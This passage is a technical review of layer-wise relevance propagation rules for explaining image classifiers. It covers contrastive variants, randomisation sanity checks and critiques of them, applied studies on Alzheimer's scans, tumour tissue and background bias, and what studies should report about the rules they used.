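LRP-0 passes this test, but so would a map of pure noise that changed with the class. Images that contain several kinds of object give stronger evidence, because the relevance should move from one object to another when the class changes. LRP-0 scored higher than α1β0 in the bounding-box test on Pascal VOC, so its dependence on the class is at least partly useful, although that test used the shallower CaffeNet.

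### Subtracting the other classes

Some researchers have tried to restore the class information by subtracting relevance for competing classes. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) proposed contrastive LRP in *Understanding individual decisions of CNNs via contrastive backpropagation*. As Sixt and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Make an α1β0 map for the chosen class.
2. Make a second map that starts from the logits of all the other classes together.
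3. Divide each map by its own sum, so that the two have the same total.
4. Subtract the second map from the first and set any negative results to zero.

To illustrate this, we can add a second output, 3h2 − h1, with a logit of 5, to the small network worked by hand earlier. The α1β0 map, divided by its sum, is (0.67, 0, 0.33) for the first output and (0.33, 0.67, 0) for the second. Subtracting the second map from the first gives (0.33, −0.67, 0.33). The input x2, which had zero relevance for the first class, now has negative relevance. This agrees with the effect of removing x2, which raises the first output from 1 to 9 and lowers the second from 5 to −3. The fourth step then sets this negative value to zero, leaving (0.33, 0, 0.33).

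*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) weights the competing classes by their probability. The chosen class starts with a relevance of p(1 − p), where p is its probability, and every other class starts with −pq, where q is that class's probability. If the probabilities are 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "car", an explanation of "cat" starts with 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. Of the competing classes, the most probable one therefore has the most influence on the result.

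Unlike an ordinary map, a contrastive map shows only the evidence that distinguishes one class from others. If fur supports "cat" and "dog" equally, it cancels and disappears from the map, even though the network relied on it for both. The relevances also no longer add up to the logit. In both methods, the positive and negative amounts balance either before the backward pass begins or before any clipping, so the total is zero apart from the bias share.

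Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not stop the convergence. In the example with two neurons per layer, the difference between the maps after five layers is (0.0024, −0.0024). An analyst can rescale this to the full colour range, but the pattern is always (1, −1) or its reverse, whichever classes the analyst compares. Larger layers allow more patterns, but the ones that shrink most slowly come to dominate the difference. In the simulation of VGG-16, the difference was lost in rounding error.

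They make the same objection to contrastive Excitation Backprop, which subtracts a term computed from the negated weights of the last layer. The subtraction made the maps depend more on the class, but they argue that adding more fully connected layers would remove this gain. Contrastive methods are most convincing in networks where the original maps still differ noticeably between classes. Where the maps are almost identical, keeping negative relevance in the upper layers addresses the cause more directly.

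### Replacing learned weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a randomisation test in *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018). The researcher replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, makes a new map, and compares it with the original. They then randomise the layer before it as well, and so on toward the input until no learned weights remain. A method whose maps hardly change can't be explaining what the network learned.

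Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation, which removes negative values from the gradient at each layer, failed the test. Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP. When they randomised some convolutional layers of VGG-16, the converging methods still gave nearly the same map, with an SSIM close to 1. They found the same division between methods on ResNet-50.

Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the entire α1β0 map, because the random weights can make the logit negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and used the higher similarity.

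The composite did better on VGG-16, where its maps changed under randomisation, but only in the same limited way as before. The random weights made some parts of the image stronger or weaker in the maps, while the structure within each part stayed much the same.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another explanation for why such maps survive randomisation. It argues that they represent the input information the network uses in its decision, rather than how much each input matters. On that reading, a clear outline of a dog shows what reached the upper layers, and its brightest pixels are not necessarily the strongest evidence for "dog".

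### The case against ranking methods by this test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, dispute what the randomisation test shows. Five of the six authors also wrote the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. They start from the finding that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do worse than gradient methods under randomisation, but clearly better when the researcher blurs the most relevant image regions. They compared the two kinds of test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0.

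Their first objection is that the test rewards noise. SSIM compares small patches of two maps, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.9, the factor is about 0.9. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is nearly zero. Binder and colleagues prove that maps with zero covariance get the lowest expected similarity among maps whose covariance is not negative, and the lowest similarity counts as the best result. They prove similar results for rank correlation and squared differences.

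A method can therefore improve its result on the randomisation test by adding noise to its maps. This matters for LRP-0, whose maps are noisy in deep networks. Low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation may mean that the original map depended on the learned weights in an informative way, or just that the noise changed.

Their second objection is that a correct map should keep some of its structure. If only the upper layers are randomised, the lower layers still detect the features they learned. If none of them responds to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, so the lake should stay blank in the new map. Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 by replacing the weights above layer 12 with five different sets of random weights. They used a composite with gamma in the convolutional layers, where γ fell from 1 to 0.01, and LRP-0 in the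 fully connected layers. The outline of a fish and the contours of fingers remained visible, while the lake and grass stayed irrelevant.

Strong activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Suppose a neuron has two groups with the same number of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues proved that if the stronger group's total is positive, the probability that random weights make the weaker group contribute more is at most about 3%. If the weaker group has 100 times as many inputs, this limit rises to 25%. The probabilities they estimated from the activations of the three networks were low.

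Randomising weights also changes some networks less than users of the test assume. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the logits still correlated strongly with the originals. They split the relevance into the part that passed through the skip connection and a smaller part that passed through the random weights. Only the smaller part changed much. A map that changed completely would therefore have misrepresented this network.

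Binder and colleagues also point to a problem with ignoring signs. The original test compared absolute relevances, and later work found that integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a reference image and the actual one, passes when the comparison keeps the sign. Comparing absolute values could also hide a change in a composite map if randomisation turned a region from positive (red) to negative (blue).

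They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This is a good argument against treating LRP-0's lower SSIM as a reason to prefer it to a composite. It is a weaker defence of α1β0. The persistence of learned features explains why a map stays partly similar, but α1β0 maps of VGG-16 stayed almost identical, even when Sixt and colleagues changed the class and left the network intact. The reply does not dispute the theorem about non-negative matrices or the principle that changing the network should change the explanation.

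### Maps and paths after full randomisation

*Playing the Network Backward* includes a version of the test in which no learned weights remain. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the α2β1 maps with ε = 0.5 still had a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value with the original maps, the highest of all the methods tested. On VGG-16, the correlation for the epsilon rule was 0.341. Comparing edge patterns in the maps gave 0.469 and 0.457, respectively.

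This similarity must come from the photograph and the design of the network, because the lower layers are random too and contain no learned features. Random filters still respond to edges, for example, and respond little to a uniform sky. Part of the resemblance between an LRP map and the object in the photograph therefore requires no learning, under both the epsilon and alpha-beta rules. The two correlations come from different networks, so they don't show which rule depends more on the learned weights.

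The same study also measures how much randomisation changes the backward calculation, using the Hellinger distance between the probabilities of the game's backward paths before and after randomisation. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two networks have no path in common. It rose as soon as the first layer was randomised and then stayed near the value for a fully random network. Images whose maps changed little did not tend to have smaller distances; the correlation between the two measures was at most 0.19 in absolute value.

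So the paths had changed even where the maps still looked similar. *Playing the Network Backward* accepts that the maps fail the randomisation test and attributes the loss of information to the last step, which sums all the paths that end at the same pixel.

The distance can't help an analyst choose between α1β0 and α2β1, because it compares where the paths go, not the weights that α and β give them. It covers the gradient and alpha-beta games but has no separate version for the epsilon rule.

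The distance can also be large between two networks that work the same way. Swapping the positions of h1 and h2 in the small network, along with their weights, would send the paths through different neurons and increase the distance, but every output and relevance map would stay the same.

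## Applied studies and what their choice of rule allows them to say

Researchers who apply LRP to a practical problem often make all their maps with one rule, so they can't tell whether another rule would have led to the same finding. Of the image studies discussed here, one on Alzheimer's disease compared several values of β, and one on biased training data compared the epsilon rule with Gradient×Input. The others do not report testing a second rule, though the formulas and proofs suggest what it might change.

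### Five values of β on Alzheimer's scans

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, asked which parts of the brain lead a network to classify an MRI scan as showing Alzheimer's disease. Their network, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, classified 88% of the test scans correctly. They made maps for the class "Alzheimer's" with β at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, covering the range from α1β0 to α2β1.

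The maps looked similar at every β but became sparser as β rose. Böhle and colleagues attribute the sparsity to the fact that each neuron in the later layers covers an area that can include both damaged and healthy tissue. When β is above zero, the healthy tissue reduces the relevance of nearby damaged tissue, so a small damaged structure could fade from the map. They therefore used β = 0 for their main results.

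They also compared the relevance in the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, with its volume. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there:

| β | Correlation between relevance and volume |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.560 |
| 0.25 | −0.562 |
| 0.5 | −0.525 |
| 0.75 | −0.457 |
| 1 | −0.361 |

Squaring the correlations shows that volume accounts for 31% of the variation in relevance at β = 0 but only 13% at β = 1. The choice of rule thus affects the strength of the relationship but not its direction. Böhle and colleagues take the trend as a reason to prefer a β near zero, which assumes that the network relies on hippocampal shrinkage as much as the β = 0 maps suggest. If the network relies on shrinkage less, the weaker correlation at β = 1 could be more accurate.

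How much β affected the ranking of brain regions depended on the measure. The ten regions with the highest total relevance changed least, though large regions collect more relevance because of their size, which may explain some of this stability. The ranking by relevance per unit of volume was somewhat less stable. The ranking by gain, which divides a region's relevance by the average for healthy people, changed considerably between distant values of β. Böhle and colleagues suggest that sparser maps leave very little relevance in healthy brains, which inflates the ratio. For example, if a region's relevance falls from 0.02 to 0.01 in a patient and from 0.01 to 0.001 in healthy people, its gain rises from 2 to 10.

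This is a problem when comparing patients with healthy people. Böhle and colleagues found much more relevance in the patients' maps, but conservation explains part of that difference. Each map starts from the network's score for Alzheimer's, which was typically between 0 and 0.5 for healthy people. Apart from the bias share, the map of a patient with a score of 0.9 contains nine times as much relevance as that of a healthy person with a score of 0.1, whichever regions the score was based on. Ranking regions by gain avoids this problem, because a higher score raises every region's gain by the same factor, but gain is also the measure that depended most on β.

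Böhle and colleagues list the sensitivity of maps to parameters such as β as a limitation, but describe their own maps as relatively robust. Their data support this claim for the general pattern, but less so for the strength of the hippocampus correlation or the ranking by gain.

### A viewer that combines two rules

Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, built a viewer for inspecting individual patients' maps. They trained a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers on 663 scans and tested it on 1,655 people from three other groups. The network distinguished people with Alzheimer's dementia from healthy people about as well as hippocampal volume alone.

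Dyrba and colleagues describe their rule as α1β0, which considers only positive relevance, and cite Böhle and colleagues as one source for this choice. However, they applied α1β0 only in the convolutional layers and used the epsilon rule, with ε = 10⁻¹⁰, in the fully connected ones. With α1β0 in every layer, the viewer could show only evidence for the class. The epsilon rule lets negative relevance through, and the viewer plots both positive and negative relevance for each brain slice.

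Their formula for the epsilon rule adds ε to a denominator that contains only positive weights, which would also exclude negative relevance if taken literally. The plots suggest that they used the ordinary rule, but confirming this would require checking the code. In either case, a region without negative relevance could still have counted against Alzheimer's, because α1β0 leaves out negative contributions in the convolutional layers.

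In one test group, hippocampal volume had a correlation of −0.87 with relevance in the hippocampus and −0.62 with relevance in the whole brain. Part of the first correlation probably reflects the total score, because people with a smaller hippocampus tend to get a higher score for Alzheimer's and therefore have more relevance to distribute. The stronger correlation for the hippocampus itself suggests that the maps contain some information about location.

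Dyrba and colleagues trained ten further networks on overlapping parts of the training data, and the correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.88. This range is wider than the one Böhle and colleagues found between β = 0 and β = 1. Repeating an analysis with a second rule therefore doesn't replace repeating it with a second network.

The way they prepared the scans may also have strengthened the correlation. They subtracted from each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) the amount of grey matter expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and head size. A voxel with exactly the expected amount becomes zero, so α1β0 gives it no relevance, whatever the network has learned. They also trained a network on unadjusted scans, and its maps could show how much the adjustment matters.

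The best support for Dyrba and colleagues' claim about location comes from a test that doesn't use LRP. They halved the grey matter inside a 30-millimetre-wide cube in one healthy person's scan and moved the cube through the brain. The areas where this raised the predicted probability of Alzheimer's matched those in the average relevance maps. The researchers call the result preliminary because they tested only one person.

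### Tumour tissue and planted cues

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* examined whether attribution maps can reveal what a tumour classifier has learned, including its mistakes. It used GoogLeNet on microscope images of skin, breast and lung tissue, with the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the fully connected layer and α1β0 in the convolutional layers. It cites earlier results by Montavon and colleagues for these settings. It reports no comparison with another LRP rule, but suggests that other methods that produce fine-grained maps would offer the same benefits.

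In one experiment, the researchers replaced a corner of every tumour image with a single-colour square of 5 by 5 pixels. The network then classified every test image correctly, and its maps marked the square instead of the cells. In another experiment, they left dead tissue out of the training images, and the maps showed positive relevance for "tumour" in half of the dead areas they examined.

These conclusions depend only on the map putting relevance in the right place. Other rules would probably also reveal a cue as strong as the square, unless preprocessing mapped its colour to zero. A researcher looking for unknown cues should therefore use the box or flat rule in the pixel layer.

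The study also compared the maps with 8,486 cells that a pathologist had labelled. This comparison used only positive relevance, so it can't show whether blue areas counted against "tumour". The maps did worse on skin images because immune cells near the tumours received small positive relevances. A rule that keeps negative contributions in the convolutional layers might give those cells a different sign, so we can't tell from this composite alone how they affected the score.

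One of its findings does depend on sign. The maps contained both red and blue when half of the training examples showed tumours, but were almost entirely red when 80% did. The network also found more of the tumours at 80%. The composite can show the difference in the maps because the epsilon rule passes on negative relevance from the last layer, whereas α1β0 would not.

The researchers treat the total relevance of each image patch as the amount of evidence the network finds for the class, and their choice of ε = 1 affects these amounts. Ignoring biases, a patch with a logit of 9 keeps 90% of its relevance in the last layer, or 8.1, while a patch with a logit of 1 keeps only half, or 0.5. The totals in the maps therefore differ by a factor of about 16, although the logits differ by a factor of 9.

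### Looking for watermarks in many maps

Researchers also use relevance maps to find misleading cues that they did not plant. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recounts how Lapuschkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. One map can raise suspicion of such a cue, but a few maps that look fine don't rule it out, because not every image contains it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps from many images. A person then looks at each group to work out what the network relied on.

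Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy identifies the images affected by a cue. For one test, they put a watermark on every image, usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the rest, and trained a ResNet-18 to tell smiling faces from others. Only ten of the 1,000 images used for training and validation showed an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 images to this group, but only six belonged there.

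SpRAy gave reliable labels only for the simplest cue, the brightness of a plain background. For a network that used gender to predict hair colour, it often sorted the images by background colour rather than by gender. In some tissue images, it picked out black bars that happened to appear in only one class. Such results may still help by pointing to another possible cue, but they don't identify the images a researcher needs to correct the original fault.

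These labelling errors can make correction less effective. Before correction, the smile classifier's average accuracy over the four combinations of smile and watermark was 51.3%. One method, which makes the network less sensitive to the watermark, raised this to 68.7% with the true labels but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. Another method alters images until the network's prediction changes, then adds the misleading ones to the training data with correct labels. It reached 79.6% without using labels for which images had a bold watermark.

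Delzer and Bender tried several settings in Zennit but give no results for individual rules, so their study can't show which rule is best for SpRAy. They found that clear-looking maps often failed to produce useful groups, while less attractive ones sometimes worked well. They suggest that maps need to be consistent within a group and different between groups. Cleaner-looking maps are therefore not enough reason to choose a composite for this task.

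In one of their maps, for a face that was not smiling, the mouth had positive relevance for "not smiling" and a bold watermark had negative relevance. A map made with α1β0 in every layer could not have shown this conflict.

### Training a network to ignore the background

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, made relevance maps part of training. Their classifier, called ISNet, learns to avoid both wrong answers and relevance outside the object. For each training image, the method has four steps:

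1. Make a relevance map for every class, using the box rule in the pixel layer and the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 elsewhere.
2. Take the absolute value of each relevance and divide it by the average absolute relevance on the object.
3. Calculate a penalty from the values in the background.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce this penalty together with the usual classification error.

An additional penalty keeps the total absolute relevance on the object within a normal range. Training requires images with the object outlined, but the finished classifier runs without outlines or attribution maps.

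The method uses maps for every class because a network could use the background without this showing in the map for the predicted class. Suppose a watermark usually appears with class A. If training penalised only the map for A, the network could use the watermark to lower the logits of the other classes. It would still predict A, and the map for A would have a clean background, because the watermark's influence would appear only as negative relevance in the other maps.

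For the same reason, α1β0 is a poor choice here. It gives no relevance to a background pixel like x2 in the small worked network, so the penalty would miss that pixel's influence. The epsilon rule gives x2 negative relevance, which the penalty would count.

Bassi and colleagues write that gamma and alpha-beta rules did not protect against background cues in preliminary experiments, but give no figures or parameter values. They suggest that the gamma rule ignores negative evidence and that deep Taylor decomposition does not justify the alpha-beta rule. Neither explanation is convincing in general, because the gamma rule keeps much of the negative evidence when γ is small, and deep Taylor decomposition was meant to justify α1β0. Losing negative evidence could explain a failure of α1β0 or of the gamma rule with a very large γ, but α2β1 would need a separate test.

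Their main experiments do include a comparison of rules. They added a circle, triangle or square to the training images, with the shape depending on the class. They then tested the networks on images with the same link between shape and class, without shapes, and with misleading shapes. The table gives the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier:

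| Images and network | Background penalty | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, VGG-19 | None | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| | Gradient×Input | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| | Epsilon | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| Chest X-rays, DenseNet-121 | None | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| | Gradient×Input | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.417 |
| | Epsilon | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Faces, DenseNet-121 | None | 0.974 | 0.641 | 0.398 |
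| | Gradient×Input | 0.496 | 0.499 | 0.503 |
| | Epsilon | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807 |

On VGG-19, both penalties made the network ignore the shapes and led to almost the same scores. On the much deeper DenseNet-121, the epsilon version did far better. Bassi and colleagues attribute this difference to the noise in Gradient×Input maps of deep networks. The box rule, which had improved accuracy in preliminary tests, may also have contributed, since the Gradient×Input version did not use it.

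The epsilon version also did better on real data from new sources. On chest X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images, its F1 score for detecting COVID-19 and pneumonia was 0.773, compared with 0.546 for an ordinary DenseNet-121. For tuberculosis, the scores were 0.738 and 0.566. These scores measure the network's answers, so they don't depend on how anyone interprets a map.

After this kind of training, a clean background in an epsilon map is not independent evidence that the network ignores the background, because the training directly minimised background relevance. In principle, neurons that respond to the background could have pre-activations so small that ε absorbs most of their relevance, while larger weights in the next layer preserve their effect. The tests with missing and misleading shapes are therefore essential. ISNet's scores hardly changed in them, which shows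 that it ignored the shapes.

### What different claims require

These studies make several kinds of claim, and each needs something different from the rule:

| Claim | What the map needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence for a class lies in this region | Relevance in the right place | The map may mark prominent features that matter little for this class |
| This region counts against the class | Negative contributions in the layers where they matter | α1β0 leaves them out |
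| These features distinguish one class from another | Maps that change with the class | α1β0 can give nearly the same map for both |
| Patients differ from healthy people | The same rule and explained class for everyone | Higher scores bring more relevance to every region |
| This region accounts for a certain share of the score | Conservation and a known bias share | ε absorbs different amounts in different images |

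Claims about location are the easiest to support, and the planted square shows that a composite can support them. Covering or changing the region, as Dyrba and colleagues did with the cube, is still worthwhile because this test does not depend on the LRP rule.

A map for one class is not enough to support a claim about what distinguishes it from another. In a network with two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If a brain region raises the logits for "Alzheimer's" and "healthy" by 2 each, it can appear red in the map for "Alzheimer's" without making that answer any more likely. Starting the backward pass from the difference between the two logits addresses this, provided the rule keeps enough information about the class. The proofs and experiments on other networks give reason to doubt that α1β0 does. Böhle and colleagues used α1β0 in a network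 with two fully connected layers and made maps only for "Alzheimer's". Maps of the same scans for "healthy" would show how much of the pattern is specific to the disease.

Claims about how much a region matters are the hardest to support. A study can report a region's share of the score as a property of the map, but showing how much the network depends on that region requires altering it and measuring the change in the score.

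### When the software decides

An analyst may use a rule simply because the software provides it. In their January 2026 paper on Zennit, Anders and colleagues list only the epsilon rule for the LRP function in Captum, a library for explaining neural networks. A study that uses this function and reports only "LRP" has probably applied the epsilon rule in every layer, and its maps may be close to Gradient×Input.

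Using a different rule can undermine an attempt to repeat a study. Dyrba and colleagues used version 1.0.9 of the iNNvestigate package, with the α1β0 rule in the convolutional layers. If another team analysed the same network with the epsilon rule throughout, its maps could differ even though both teams had applied LRP correctly. The second team might then wrongly conclude that the original finding was unreliable.

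Researchers can also take a rule from earlier papers, as Dyrba and colleagues did in part from Böhle and colleagues. Keeping small damaged areas visible is a reasonable argument for β = 0, but it doesn't apply to a study of what counted against a diagnosis.

### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method for dividing a prediction among its inputs depends on assumptions, and that studies should report these along with the map. They propose a ten-item checklist for doing so, and cite a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

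For LRP, they identify the main assumption as the conservation rule, meaning the way the method passes a quantity back through the network. The name of the rule is not enough to reproduce a map, as the applied studies show. A report should include at least the following:

- **The rule in each layer**, including the pixel layer, with its formula and the sign convention for β. It should also say how the software treats biases and batch normalisation.
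- **The parameters.** For the epsilon rule, the fraction of the score that ε absorbed is more informative than ε alone.
- **The explained output**, meaning which class the map explains and whether relevance starts from the logit or the probability. The scores that Böhle and colleagues describe lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they started from the probability.
- **The treatment of sign.** The tissue study used only positive relevance for its cell test, while Bassi and colleagues used absolute values for training.
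- **A repeat with a second rule**, using the same network, images and explained output.

The second rule should differ in a way that matters for the claim. Changing ε from 0.001 to 0.01 often changes the map very little, so agreement between those two maps is weak support. For a study that used α1β0 throughout, a composite with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers would be a better test, because it can show negative relevance and depends more on the class. If the claim concerns suppression inside the convolutional layers, those layers also need a rule that keeps negative contributions, such as α2β1 or gamma with a moderate γ.

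Researchers should then compare the finding itself as well as the appearance of the maps. Böhle and colleagues did this by reporting the hippocampus correlation for all five values of β. If a finding disappears or changes sign under the second rule, researchers can still describe each map, but they need to test the network itself before drawing a conclusion about what it used.
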